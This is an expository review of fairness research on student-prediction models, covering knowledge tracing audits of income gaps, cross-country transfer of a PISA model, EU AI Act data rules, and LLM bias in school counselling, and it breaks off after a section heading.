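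This method is attractive because a developer doesn't have to decide in advance who might be at a disadvantage. A model that treated both sides of every possible division of students equally would also treat rich and poor equally. But no real model can do that, because someone could always put the students it overrates on one side and those it underrates on the other. The method therefore has to limit which divisions it searches, and the limited search isn't guaranteed to find the one between rich and poor.

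Suppose a model overrates 200 students who guess quickly and underrates 200 who check their work. The most unequal division of students separates these two groups. If half of each group is poor, retraining will correct both errors, but a smaller error against poor students may remain.

Marras (2023), in *Protected Attributes Tell Us Who, Behavior Tells Us How*, argues that behaviour deserves attention because demographic attributes are only a noisy proxy for it. The study clustered students by how they used a learning environment and a flipped classroom course (where students study the material before class), then repeated some clusters' records to give those types of behaviour more weight in training. This reduced bias, as did repeating records by demographic group. Weighting by behaviour helps most when poor students are at a disadvantage because they study differently, for example by logging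 on late at night from a shared computer, and less when the disadvantage does not show in their behaviour.

Developers still need sensitive-attribute labels to check whether a fairness method that doesn't use them has worked. In *Learning Fair Models without Sensitive Attributes*, Zhu and Wang (2022) could check how accurately their model inferred people's hidden attributes only because their datasets, on subjects such as salaries and credit, included the true values.

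### Which results can be compared

| Method | Family data needed | What it treats as fair | Effect on a real gap in skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairCD | Attribute for every student | Estimates independent of the attribute | Removes it, if training succeeds |
| FACD | Attribute and other background features for every student | Background summary unchanged when the attribute changes | Leaves most of it |
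| FairLISA | Attribute for some students | Estimates from which another network can't guess the attribute | Shrinks it |
| FairWISA | None | Equal treatment of the groups it infers | Depends on which groups it finds |

Comparisons within one paper are reasonable because the methods use the same students and the same data split. For instance, FairLISA and FairGNN can be ranked against each other, although differences of a few thousandths may be noise.

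Results from different papers mostly can't be compared, even though the papers use data from the same test. NeuralCD without any fairness method has an AUC of 0.811 in the FairLISA paper, which covers students around the world, and 0.787 in the PSCRF paper for Australia alone. Students and their answers may be harder to tell apart within one country. The PSCRF paper counts extra false alarms in three ESCS groups, while the FairLISA paper mainly measures how well an attacker can guess which of two groups a student belongs to. The FairLISA tables also omit the share of labels that was missing.

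Even the same name can refer to different measures. The FairLISA paper reports "equal opportunity", but its formula compares the groups' average prediction error on each exercise. A model that gave every student the same probability of success on an exercise could satisfy the usual definition but not this one.

A bigger problem with the attacker test is that accurate estimates can fail it. In PISA 2025, a student from the poorest quarter outscores one from the richest about one time in four. An attacker given only those scores would therefore have an AUC of about 0.75 at telling the two groups apart. Perfectly accurate scores would be much less fair by FairLISA's measure than a noisy model's estimates. The false-alarm measure doesn't have this problem, since a perfect model has no false alarms in any group.

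### Checking for bias without the data

FairLISA and FairWISA reduce the amount of family data needed to train a model, but not the amount needed to audit it. If a school knows the family income of only 50 students who graduated, half of them from poorer families, a 15-point gap between the two groups' false alarm rates would have a margin of error of about 23 points, so the school could not tell whether the model was seriously biased or not biased at all.

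Collecting more data means asking families for information they may not want to give. The FairLISA paper acknowledges that even its own method adds to this burden and to the risk of a leak. Yu and colleagues add that collecting sensitive attributes can itself be ethically problematic.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses part of this problem by listing several uses of AI in education as high-risk. These include deciding admissions, evaluating learning outcomes (also when the results steer a student's learning), assessing what level of education someone should receive, and detecting cheating in tests. A tutoring system that picks exercises based on a proficiency estimate fits the description of evaluating learning outcomes well, but a dropout warning fits the list less clearly.

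Article 10 of the Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures against them. To do this, they may "exceptionally" process special categories of personal data, which EU law otherwise largely prohibits. The processing must be strictly necessary, and is allowed only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The developer must also restrict access to the data, not share it with other parties, document why it was needed, and delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

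Under the 2024 text, these duties apply to AI systems used in education from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. It also proposed extending the permission to use special-category data for bias checks beyond high-risk AI systems. Developers should check the amended text before relying on either date.

Family wealth and nationality are not special-category data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The term covers only data on racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, health, sex life and sexual orientation, plus genetic data and biometric data used to identify someone. Nationality can come close when a record also includes home language or parents' birthplace, because together they may reveal ethnic origin. The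 EU's Court of Justice reads the list broadly. In 2022 it ruled that publishing the name of an official's partner could count as processing special-category data, because the name might reveal the official's sexual orientation.

A developer checking a tutor for bias by family income therefore doesn't need the exception in Article 10, but the rest of the GDPR still applies. The developer needs a legal basis, may collect only what the check requires, and can't freely reuse data collected for another purpose. A school that recorded incomes to award free meals would have to justify passing them to a software company.

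The school can avoid that transfer by running the check itself. The company supplies its predictions, and the school matches them to its income records and students' results, then returns only the error rates for each group. The company never sees any family's income, although the school would have to withhold error rates for groups small enough to identify a student.

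## A model trained on American students and tested in 65 countries

Researchers trained and tested each fairness method in the last two sections on the same population of students. Many school systems lack the data to train their own model and might borrow one from abroad. In *On the limits of algorithmic prediction across the globe*, Li, Song and colleagues (2021) tested how well that works by training a model on American 15-year-olds and applying it to 459,842 students in the 65 countries with suitable data from PISA 2015.

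The model predicted which students were in the top tenth in science from 283 other facts, mostly answers to PISA's questionnaire. These included the number of books at home, whether the student ate dinner after school and how nervous tests made them. Li and colleagues used a random forest, which builds many decision trees on random parts of the data and combines their predictions. Theirs had 500 trees, each reaching a prediction after at most seven questions. They trained it on 4,572 of the 5,712 American students and tested it on the rest.

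The researchers defined the top tenth separately for each country. An Indonesian student counted as a top student by outscoring nine in ten Indonesian students, regardless of how American students scored.

Ordinary accuracy is a poor measure here, because a model that never picked anyone would be right 90% of the time. Li and colleagues therefore used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of top students the model finds and the share of other students it correctly leaves out. A model that picks nobody scores 50%, the same as random guessing.

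The model's balanced accuracy was 71.6% in the United States. Across countries, it averaged 60.2% and ranged from 50% in Indonesia to 74% in Sweden. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.86 with the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure that combines income, health and education. The index therefore accounts for about three-quarters of the variation in accuracy between countries.

### A score of 50% can come from a bad cutoff

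Li and colleagues describe the Indonesian result as no better than chance, but a balanced accuracy of 50% doesn't have to mean the model was picking students at random. Suppose a country has 1,000 students, with 100 in its top tenth. If the model finds 60 of those and wrongly picks 150 of the other 900, its balanced accuracy is about 72%. Now suppose hardly anyone in a poorer country gives the answers a top American student gives, so the model picks nobody. Its balanced accuracy is 50%, even if it ranked the country's students perfectly.

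The researchers also trained models to find the top half and the bottom tenth of each country's students. Their appendix gives the correlation of several results with HDI:

| Correlation with HDI | Model that looks for the top half | Model that looks for the bottom tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Share of those students found | 0.85 | −0.51 |
| Share of other students correctly left out | −0.79 | 0.71 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.74 | 0.28 |
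| AUC | 0.67 | 0.67 |

In less developed countries, the first model correctly identified fewer of the students in the top half, but also wrongly included fewer of the others, as happens when a model puts too few students in the top half. The second model correctly identified more of the weakest students, but also wrongly flagged more of the others. Both models seem to have rated students in poorer countries too low, as if they were being ranked against American students.

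The AUC, which doesn't depend on a cutoff, also fell with HDI, so the model's ranking of students got worse too. The correlation doesn't show by how much.

A bad cutoff is much easier to fix than a bad ranking. *Cross-Course Generalizability of SRL-Aligned Predictive Models Using Digital Learning Traces* (2026) tested models on university courses other than the ones they were trained on. Fixed cutoffs were almost useless when the share of at-risk students was very different, but resetting them to the new course's base rate recovered much of the loss without changing how the models ranked students. Resetting the cutoff would be even easier for Li and colleagues' task, because the top tenth is 10% of students in every country. A ministry could give students the questionnaire, score them with the American model and take the highest-scoring tenth, without any test results. Doing this in Indonesia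 would therefore probably give higher accuracy than the published figure.

The cutoff also affects what the model would be good for. Li and colleagues say the pattern is the same whichever group of students the model is meant to identify, but for the bottom tenth the link between HDI and balanced accuracy is weak, at 0.28. A ministry that used the bottom-tenth model to assign tutors would miss fewer of the weakest students than an American school would, but it would also wrongly flag many more students.

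### Are students in poorer countries harder to predict?

Li and colleagues checked whether school results depend more on luck in poorer countries, for example because power cuts interrupt lessons. If so, no model would do well there. They repeated the procedure in each country, training on local students and testing on the same students as before. The local models did significantly better than the American one, and their accuracy had no correlation with HDI (−0.01).

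So student performance is not inherently harder to predict in poorer countries. It's less clear why the American model failed there. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to differences in which facts predict achievement, but a local model also has a cutoff that suits the country, fills gaps in the data with local values and can use questions that American students never answered. The comparison measures the combined benefit of all of these.

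### Questions that mean something different elsewhere

Li and colleagues fitted a ridge regression in each of 53 countries to see which facts matter in which countries. Ridge regression is a linear formula that gives every fact a weight and keeps the weights small, so that overlapping facts don't produce extreme ones. They then checked whether each weight rose or fell with HDI. Nearly a third showed a statistically significant trend, compared with the one in twenty or so expected by chance.

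Personal ambition and enjoyment of science predicted high scores in the United States but much less so in developing countries. Books at home were also a weaker predictor there, once the formula accounted for the other factors. Eating dinner after school and using computers for scientific simulations were stronger predictors of high scores in developing countries than in rich ones.

If almost every American student eats dinner, a question about dinner can't help separate strong American students from weak ones, and a model trained on them learns to ignore the answer. In a country where some families can't afford a meal every evening, the same answer gives a lot of information about a student's home, which the model can miss.

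The importance of students' attitudes varied most with HDI. The average absolute correlation between a fact's weight and HDI was 0.26 for attitudes and about 0.16 for facts about family, school and daily life. Li and colleagues suggest that students in developing countries study more out of duty and to please their families, motives that PISA's questionnaires hardly cover. Students in different countries may also use the scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" differently, so that the same answer doesn't express the same amount of ambition.

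The paper is inconsistent about lesson time. It lists the number of weekly lessons among the facts whose importance doesn't change with development, but later lists weekly class time among those that matter less in developing countries. The second claim fits better with Lavy's finding that an extra hour of teaching raised scores less in those countries.

Missing answers may have added to the American model's losses. Li and colleagues filled every gap in every country's data with the American median, so an Indonesian student who skipped the question on books at home was assigned the median American number. They did this to imitate someone who borrows the model and knows nothing about local students, and they acknowledge that it assumes something untrue of many countries. In the American data, each fact was missing for 5.5% of students on average, and the one missing most often was missing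 for 38%.

The problem may be worse for questions that were never asked in a country. Only 53 of the 65 countries shared a set of 208 facts, while the American model used 283. If the researchers filled those gaps in the same way, every student in a country would have had the same value for a missing fact, and the model could not have used it to distinguish between them. Local medians would fix the earlier problem but not this one.

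### A group missing from the training data

Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce false alarms affecting poor Australian students, who were already in the training data. An Australian model could learn from thousands of these students' answers, and the question was how much weight it should give to the group and how much to the individual. The American model had no Indonesian students to learn from.

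The usual remedies don't work when a model is trained only on American students. A penalty for unequal errors needs training data from both groups being compared. An audit in the United States wouldn't help either, because a model could make equal errors for rich and poor Americans and still fail in Jakarta. Whoever borrows the model has to find the problem, which requires local test results.

This failure is simpler than bias within a country in one respect. The target is the top tenth of students in each country, so the base rate is 10% everywhere and calibration no longer conflicts with equal error rates. Unequal schooling between countries also cannot justify a gap in the results, so it is an error when the American model finds a smaller share of Indonesia's top students than of Sweden's. If the target were the top tenth of students worldwide, base rates would differ and calibration would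 again conflict with equal error rates.

### Borrowing, pooling or collecting

A school system can also combine several models from elsewhere instead of borrowing one foreign model or training its own. *Cross-Institutional Transfer Learning for Educational Models* (Gardner, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested this approach at four American universities, using models that predicted whether first-year students would return the next year. A model from a single other university matched the local one in some cases but not in others. Averaging the predictions of the other three universities' models gave an AUC statistically indistinguishable from the local model's at all four, without reducing fairness. The universities shared only their trained models, not student records.

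This is good news for small colleges, and one of the four universities had only about 1,000 students to train on. But even though all four are in one country and report to the same federal government, it took a year to put their records into a common format. AUC also doesn't depend on the cutoff. The share of students who returned ranged from 57% to 98%, so an average of the other universities' models could rank students well at the university with the 57% rate and still predict that far too many would return.

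It isn't certain that averaging would work across countries. A model from a neighbour at a similar level of development might do better than an American one. *Transporting Predictions via Double Machine Learning* (2025) describes the kind of case where borrowing a model is easiest to defend. Only one region of Belgium took PISA's optional test of financial literacy in 2015, and the researchers used its results to predict scores in a region that hadn't taken it. They justify this on the grounds that Belgium's regions share many policies, so the same facts should predict scores in much the same way, but that reasoning wouldn't apply to the United States and Indonesia.

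A health study shows that wealth is not the only thing that affects how well a model transfers between countries. *Few-shot Cross-country Generalization of Tabular Machine Learning and Foundation Models* (2026) describes models that predict childhood anaemia, each trained on data from one of 16 countries and tested on the other 15, for a total of 240 pairs. Models from Ghana, Guatemala, Haiti and Bolivia transferred best. Anaemia in Armenia and Liberia was hard to predict whichever country the model came from.

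Li and colleagues conclude that local data are worth collecting, but surveys as thorough as PISA are expensive and rare in poorer countries. Adjusting a borrowed model can cost less, since resetting the cutoff and replacing American medians with local ones requires only questionnaires. Checking the adjusted model requires test scores, but a small sample is enough for a rough estimate. If 500 students take a test, about 50 will be in the top tenth, so if the model finds 60% of them, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way.

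According to *A Case Study Reexamining the Cold-Start Problem in Knowledge Tracing Models* (2026), existing tests of whether learner models transfer are standalone cases. The paper also describes the risk of identifying students as a major barrier to the open datasets that a systematic test would need.

PISA 2025 would allow a repeat of Li and colleagues' experiment in more countries. But the OECD's *PISA 2025 Insights and interpretations* (2026) advises particular caution with questionnaire results from the United States, and the American model would learn from those results. A repeat might do better to train the model on students from another rich country.

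### Language models asked about a student's background

A school could also ask a language model to judge a student from a written description instead of training its own model. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026) had six models play an experienced school counsellor and answer multiple-choice questions about invented students. The descriptions were identical except for a label such as "low-income" or "affluent", with plain "a student" as the control. Some descriptions contained little besides the label, and others gave marks and attendance. The researchers collected 243,000 answers and scored each from 1 to 4.

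When the description contained little besides the label, the models rated low-income students' prospects after graduation 0.59 points below the control and affluent students' 0.39 above it. When the description also included average marks and attendance, the typical effect of a label about income or class fell from 0.31 points to 0.08 across the six kinds of decision the researchers combined. This resembles Kelley's formula, which gives the group less weight when there is more evidence about the individual. DeepSeek Reasoner was an exception, about as biased with marks as without them. GPT-5.2 was the least biased, and Grok 4.1 Fast made the sharpest distinctions by class.

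It's hard to say how much of this is error. The students were invented, so there are no results to compare the ratings with, and poorer students do on average go to university less often. A gap of one point when no other information is given might be too large or about right. The remaining gap of 0.08 is harder to defend if marks and attendance already reflect most of what matters.

Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025), in *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, found the opposite bias. They used 5 million prompts to have four open models decide on 30,000 invented college applicants. The models favoured poorer applicants even when academic performance was the same. Asking for an explanation strengthened the preference, and the models then cited the applicant's background as a reason for leniency. The two studies may not conflict, because someone can expect a poor student to have a harder path to university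 and think they deserve a place for that reason.

The students in Adamczyk and colleagues' descriptions were all American. *Compounding Disadvantage* also used Indian profiles, and the models' explanations were more complex for high-income students in both countries and simpler for students at less prestigious colleges.

Tests covering more countries have mostly concerned opinions rather than schoolwork. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) asked four models to predict the life satisfaction of 64,000 people in 64 countries. After adjusting for factors such as income and health, real differences between countries were large, and the models' predictions understated them. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) reports that most families of models simulated people's values more accurately in countries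 with a higher GDP per person. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern, although language models, unlike theirs, are trained on some text about countries such as Indonesia.

Language models are also a poor substitute for local test data. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) told models to answer a reading test as Norwegian fifth-graders. Real pupils got 69% right on average, while the models got nearly everything right, and the more capable models were less realistic. Random guessing matched the spread of real pupils' scores better than the models did. *HACHIMI* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) had more success with questionnaires. Its simulated students matched differences between real groups well on attitudes to mathematics in PISA 2022, but only moderately on well-being and classroom climate. However, the researchers assigned each simulated student an achievement level in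 advance, which is what a school would want to predict.

When schools do have students' past answers, a small specialised model is the better choice. *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate* (Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues, 2026) found that knowledge tracing models predicted students' next answers more accurately than language models did, at a tiny fraction of the cost.

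## Free school meals and the accuracy of deep knowledge tracing

A tutoring platform that trains on its own pupils has data from the poorer children it serves, unlike the American model that Li and colleagues tested abroad. Its predictions for those children can still be worse. In their 2026 audit, Dang and colleagues tested four neural knowledge tracing models on answers from Eedi, a British mathematics platform. All four predicted poorer pupils' answers slightly less accurately than other pupils', by about 0.02 AUC, though it isn't obvious that the models cause this gap.

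### Two datasets and four models

*Instructions and Guide for Diagnostic Questions* (Wang, Lamb and colleagues, 2020) describes the Eedi data, released for a machine learning competition. Pupils aged roughly 7 to 18 answer multiple-choice questions with one right answer and three wrong ones, each wrong answer meant to reveal a common misconception. The main training set has 15.9 million answers by 118,971 students to 27,613 questions, from September 2018 to May 2020. It leaves out students with fewer than 50 answers, so the audit can't show how the models perform for newcomers. The organisers also held back a random fifth of the answers to test competitors, which leaves gaps in every pupil's history.

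For some pupils, the data include a yes-or-no flag for financial disadvantage, which means they qualify for free school meals or the pupil premium, extra funding that English schools get for poorer pupils. The flag groups families just above the limit with rich ones, so it probably understates the differences between rich and poor.

The audit's other dataset comes from the Open University, a British distance-learning university that requires no previous qualifications. *Open University Learning Analytics dataset* (Kuzilek, Hlosta and Zdrahal, 2017) describes records of 32,593 students on 22 runs of seven courses in 2013 and 2014. Students get a mark from 0 to 100 for each assessment. The data include the deprivation level of the area where a student lived, but not the family's income. Dang and colleagues used 166,875 submissions from 19,822 students, about eight each.

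The four models differ in how they turn a pupil's past answers into a prediction. DKT compresses the whole history into one list of numbers and updates it after every answer. DKVMN keeps a separate entry for each underlying concept, so an answer about fractions mainly changes the entries related to fractions. For each prediction, SAKT uses the past answers themselves instead of a running summary, and gives more weight to those most relevant to the next skill. AKT does this too, but it also gives older answers less weight and learns a difficulty for each question.

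In the audit, the only input to DKT, DKVMN and SAKT was the skill that each question tests. Eedi has 296 skills and about 93 questions per skill, so these models make the same prediction for easy and hard questions on a skill.

### Slightly worse predictions for poorer pupils

The researchers trained the models on 70% of the students, used 10% for tuning and tested on the remaining 23,795. Of these, 1,702 had the free-school-meals flag and 5,085 had a record showing that they didn't qualify. Flagged students answered 52.9% of questions correctly and the others 60.0%.

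| Model | AUC, all pupils | AUC for flagged pupils minus AUC for others | ABROCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DKT | 0.765 | −0.018 | 0.018 |
| DKVMN | 0.757 | −0.018 | 0.018 |
| SAKT | 0.757 | −0.018 | 0.018 |
| AKT | 0.807 | −0.023 | 0.023 |

Chance alone can raise ABROCA above zero, but it probably doesn't explain the values here. When the researchers shuffled the income labels 200 times, no shuffle produced a value as high as the real one for any model. The same test on Eedi showed almost no difference between girls and boys (ABROCA of 0.004 or less).

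ABROCA matches the gap in AUC in every row, so the flagged pupils' ROC curve lies below the other pupils' curve almost everywhere. Given a right and a wrong answer from the same group, the models order them correctly about two fewer times in a hundred for flagged pupils.

The gap doesn't have to mean that the models misjudge what flagged pupils know. These pupils have shorter histories, with an average of 148 answers in the test set compared with 180 for other pupils, and they may also guess more. If a model ranked both groups' considered answers equally well, with an AUC of 0.765, but 6% of the flagged pupils' answers were blind guesses among the four options, their AUC would fall to about 0.747. That drop is as large as the gap for DKT.

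There is some evidence that flagged pupils rush. *An exploration of bias and fairness in Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* (Day, 2023), an undergraduate project at the University of Edinburgh, examined a smaller set of Eedi answers. Flagged pupils gave a larger share of their answers in under a minute than other pupils did. On these quick answers, other pupils were right 21% more often than flagged pupils, compared with 12% more often on slower answers.

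The yes-or-no predictions seem to show a bigger problem. With a 50% cutoff, the models predicted a correct answer 11 to 12 percentage points less often for flagged pupils than for others, although flagged pupils actually answered correctly only 7 points less often. Equalized odds compares how often a model predicts a correct answer for each group, separately for questions pupils got right and questions they got wrong. The larger of these two gaps was about 9 points for every model, and the other published figures imply that DKT's smaller gap was nearly as large. When pupils answered correctly, DKT therefore wrongly predicted a mistake about 9 points more often for flagged pupils than for others.

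But a perfectly calibrated model would show similar gaps. If its scores followed bell curves on the scale of the one-parameter model, with DKT's AUC in both groups, it would predict "correct" for 81.8% of the right answers from other pupils and 73.4% of those from flagged pupils. It would also predict "correct" for 45.4% of the other pupils' wrong answers and 34.6% of the flagged pupils' wrong answers. These gaps of roughly 8 and 11 points come entirely from the difference in base rates, and the audited models' gaps are no larger overall.

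So the error rates are about what an accurate model would produce when one group gets fewer answers right. They don't prove that the four models are well calibrated, because Dang and colleagues didn't report calibration by income and ABROCA doesn't measure it.

### Why the most accurate model had the widest gap

AKT's ABROCA was 0.005 higher than DKT's. The researchers compared both models on the same resampled pupils, and the 95% interval for the difference was 0.0025 to 0.0068. Retraining each model from different random starting points hardly changed the results.

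AKT's difficulty values are probably why its AUC and ABROCA are higher than DKT's. AKT represents each question by its skill plus an adjustment that depends on the question's difficulty, an idea taken from the one-parameter (Rasch) model. When Dang and colleagues removed only the difficulty values, AUC fell from 0.807 to 0.766 and ABROCA fell from 0.023 to 0.018, both almost the same as DKT's.

The Open University results fit this explanation. Each assessment in that dataset counts as its own skill, so a separate difficulty for each question adds nothing. AKT was no more accurate than the other models on it, and its ABROCA for gender was about the same as theirs.

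AKT's extra accuracy may come from being given the identity of each question, not from its design. Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing When to Defer*, gave DKT, SAKT and AKT this information on another set of Eedi answers, and all three had an AUC between 0.762 and 0.768. If DKT gains accuracy from question identity, it might also show the wider income gap, but nobody has tested this.

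It's less clear why difficulty values help flagged pupils less. Dang and colleagues suggest that the values may partly reflect which pupils are given which questions. For example, if teachers set a question mainly for their top classes, it will look easier than it is, and the model may then overestimate a weaker pupil's chance of answering it correctly. Guessing could also contribute, because a question's difficulty is of little use in predicting whether a blind guess will be right.

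Flagged pupils almost certainly get better predictions from AKT than from DKT, although they gain a little less than other pupils. AKT's AUC is about 4 points higher overall, and its income gap is only half a point wider. It therefore seems wrong to say, as the researchers do, that AKT's accuracy comes partly at the expense of disadvantaged groups. One remedy they propose after a failed audit is to return to an earlier model, which here would probably make predictions worse for the pupils the remedy is meant to protect.

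### Two remedies that changed little

Dang and colleagues tried reweighting, which makes some answers count more than others in training. The weight for each combination of group and result is:

weight = share of the group × share of the result / share of the combination

On Eedi, this reweighting gives a flagged pupil's right answer a weight of about 1.11 and a wrong answer about 0.88, so that both groups appear to answer about 58% of questions correctly. Such reweighting mostly moves estimates up or down, while ABROCA depends only on their order, so it was unlikely to reduce ABROCA. It could also do harm if it raised flagged pupils' estimates above their real results, because a tutor would then offer them less help, as Hounzinhin, Ratnani and El Akri (2026) point out in *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It*.

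The other remedy was adversarial training against a second network, which was trained to identify flagged pupils from a model's internal summary. With this training at full strength, the second network did no better than chance, but ABROCA still hardly changed and AUC on Eedi fell by 0.4 to 0.7 points.

Across both remedies and both datasets, ABROCA changed by at most 0.0015 in all but one case. The exception was AKT with adversarial training on the Open University data, where ABROCA for gender fell from 0.019 to 0.004, a drop that could have been due to chance. AUC also fell, from 0.839 to 0.711, so the model became much worse for everyone.

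The adversarial training could have been faulty. To check, the researchers ran it at a tenth of the strength on the Open University data. The second network then learned to recognise gender from DKT's summaries but not from AKT's, so the check is weaker for AKT.

These results are compatible with the tests of FairLISA, which made it harder for another network to guess a student's group from proficiency estimates. A model can contain no information about family income and still predict one group's answers less accurately. If the gap comes from noisier answers or sparser records, as Dang and colleagues suspect, changing the weights or hiding the group won't fix it. Dang and colleagues didn't test separate cutoffs for each group.

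### Audits of the older Bayesian models

Many tutoring programs still use Bayesian knowledge tracing, a method from the 1990s that uses four probabilities for each skill: the chance that a pupil already knows it, the chance of learning it at each step, the chance of guessing correctly without knowing it, and the chance of making a mistake despite knowing it.

Suppose a pupil has a 50% chance of knowing a skill, and the chances of learning, guessing and slipping are 10%, 20% and 10%. A correct answer raises the estimated chance that the pupil knows the skill to 84%, and a wrong one lowers it to 20%. The estimate depends only on the skill and the pupil's answers, not on family background.

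Zambrano, Zhang and Baker (2024), in *Investigating Algorithmic Bias on Bayesian Knowledge Tracing and Carelessness Detectors*, audited this kind of model in MATHia, an American mathematics tutor, using data from 5,856 students in one school district. The AUC was 0.783 for economically disadvantaged students and 0.779 for others, so predictions were very slightly better for the poorer group.

About 72% of the students in that district were economically disadvantaged, so the model learned mostly from them. On Eedi, only a quarter of the pupils with a known income status had the flag. Zambrano and colleagues also point out that the students came from one school district and that the developers had spent years adjusting MATHia's content to fit the model. Because there are so many differences, the comparison can't show that older models are fairer than neural ones.

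The two audits also interpret similar numbers differently. Zambrano and colleagues call their largest gap between separate groups, 0.017, modest and see no evidence of bias. Dang and colleagues call a gap of 0.018 real bias. The 0.017 gap was between 14 Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander students and 132 Asian students in the American data, so it could easily be due to chance, while the Eedi gap could not. But a larger sample only makes it more certain that a gap exists, and doesn't make a gap of 0.018 more harmful.

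Dang and colleagues accept that differences of about 0.02 are small and don't claim that they harm pupils immediately, but argue that they matter because they are systematic and persist after the standard remedies. For comparison, Mitton and colleagues raised AUC by about as much, 1.9 to 2.4 points, when their models passed the least certain 20% of predictions to a teacher. A gap of this size is worth knowing about, but on its own it is a weak reason to reject a tutor.

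Barrett, Day and Gal, in *Improving Model Fairness with Time-Augmented Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, reached a more worrying conclusion about the Bayesian model, finding bias by income support and gender on public data. They attribute this to the model ignoring answer speed. In Day's project on Eedi data, among pupils who had once answered three questions in a row correctly on a topic, the model's estimate of mastery was 32% higher for those without the income-support flag. The difference was 13% for pupils with a run of five and 10% for those with a run of ten.

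But a run of three is weak evidence of mastery. If flagged pupils with a short run knew less on average, the model's lower estimates for them would be correct, and the difference would shrink as the run got longer, which it did. Across all pupils, the model's estimates were about 30% lower for flagged pupils, who were also about 30% less likely to have a run of ten.

Day then built a version that treats a quick wrong answer as more likely to be a slip, multiplying the chance of a slip by 2.5 for answers in under a minute. In the example above, a quick wrong answer would lower the estimate to 31% instead of 20%. The new version cut the 32% difference to 18% and the 10% difference to 6%. But Day chose the multipliers by judgement and also replaced each topic's settings with a single average, so speed may not explain all of the improvement. The new estimates matched runs of three better than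 before and runs of ten worse, which suggests that the new version raised everyone's estimates.

### Larger gaps within single skills

Overall averages can hide large gaps on particular skills. Dang and colleagues calculated AKT's ABROCA separately for 195 skills on which each income group had given at least 100 test answers. The median was 0.029, compared with 0.018 when they shuffled the labels. The highest was 0.122, about five times the overall figure.

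After a correction for multiple testing, the gaps on 39 of the 195 skills were still significant. That number is an upper limit, because the researchers shuffled single answers here instead of whole pupils. The figure of 0.122 is probably also too high, because the largest of 195 noisy estimates tends to be inflated by chance. ABROCA doesn't show the direction of a gap, so AKT may predict flagged pupils' answers better than other pupils' on some of these skills.

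Stinar, Lee and colleagues, in *Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing for Math Learners of Different Reading Ability*, found a similar pattern in MATHia. They grouped 8,549 students by estimated reading ability, not income. Their "emerging readers" were roughly the quarter of each year's students whom another model rated least likely to pass a state English test.

Overall, the Bayesian model underestimated the gap between the two groups because it overrated emerging readers slightly and underrated other students. In 2021–22, emerging readers had a mastery rate of 68.7% on the researchers' measure, while the model's average prediction was 70.8%. Other students had a mastery rate of 77.6%, while the average prediction was 75.2%.

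Stinar and colleagues still describe a small bias against emerging readers, because the model predicted mastery for them less often. Their measure, statistical parity, counts any gap in predicted mastery as bias, even one that reflects a real difference in skill. By this measure, the model was biased against emerging readers on 36 of the 50 skills. The gap was under 1 point for geometric transformations and 26 points for applying exponents. The researchers don't give the actual gap for each skill, so the 26 points could be an error, a real difference in skill or both. Reweighting barely changed these figures.

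Their suggested remedy is more promising than reweighting. The tutor could estimate reading as a separate skill alongside mathematics. A wrong answer to a wordy question would then count partly against the student's reading instead of entirely against their knowledge of exponents. This might also help on Eedi if long questions explain some of the worst skills, but the audit doesn't list those skills.

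### An Open University result that depends on the pass mark

Knowledge tracing needs each result to be right or wrong, but Open University assessments are marked out of 100. The official pass mark is 40, and about 96% of submissions reach it, which leaves few failures for a model to learn from. Dang and colleagues therefore counted a mark of 70 or more as correct, and 70% of submissions reach that threshold.

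They then repeated the audit with two other marks. The table gives the range of ABROCA across the four models:

| Mark that counts as correct | Women compared with men | Students from more deprived areas compared with the middle group |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.032 to 0.039, significant | 0.032 to 0.039, significant |
| 60 | 0.007 to 0.014, not significant | Not given |
| 70 | 0.015 to 0.019, significant | 0.004 to 0.005, not significant |

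The results at 40 are only just significant, with p-values of up to 0.045 for gender and 0.040 for deprivation, before any correction for testing many groups. Even at 70, the result for gender remained significant for only three of the four models after this correction.

An auditor who chose a cutoff mark of 70 would report bias by gender but not by deprivation. One who chose 60 would find no bias by gender, and one who chose 40 would find both kinds. The findings differ partly because the mark changes what the model predicts. With 40 it predicts who will fail, and with 70 it predicts who will do well. A university that wants to help struggling students should care most about the results at 40, but the evidence there is weakest because so few submissions fail. Students who don't submit an assessment have no result in the data, so the audit leaves out many of those who most need help.

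### Pupils with no income label

About 71% of the Eedi students have no record of whether they qualify for free school meals, so the income result describes fewer than a third of them, and those students aren't typical. Students with a known income status answered about 58% of the test questions correctly, compared with 64% for those whose gender was on record. They averaged 172 answers each, compared with about 130 across the whole test set.

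One possible reason is that schools that use Eedi heavily are more likely to supply full pupil records. If so, the models have more information about labelled pupils than about others, and predictions for unlabelled pupils who are eligible for free school meals could be worse than the audit suggests. The income gap among unlabelled pupils could be wider or narrower than 0.02, and a larger sample with the same missing records wouldn't show which.

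State schools in England know which pupils qualify for free school meals, because their funding depends on it, so they could check Eedi's predictions against their own records. Mitton and colleagues, most of whom work at Eedi, have compared how often their models pass uncertain predictions to a teacher for pupils of different ability, gender and year group, but not for pupils of different family income.

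## What it costs to remove a group gap from a tutor's predictions

The remedies that Dang and colleagues tried on Eedi barely changed how well the models ranked poorer pupils' answers. A developer might instead try to close a simpler gap, the lower average chance of success that models predict for poorer pupils. This is possible, but it makes the predictions less accurate if the two groups' results really differ. Hounzinhin and colleagues calculated the smallest possible loss of accuracy and tested a way to forecast the loss before a developer changes the tutor.

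### What erasure takes with it

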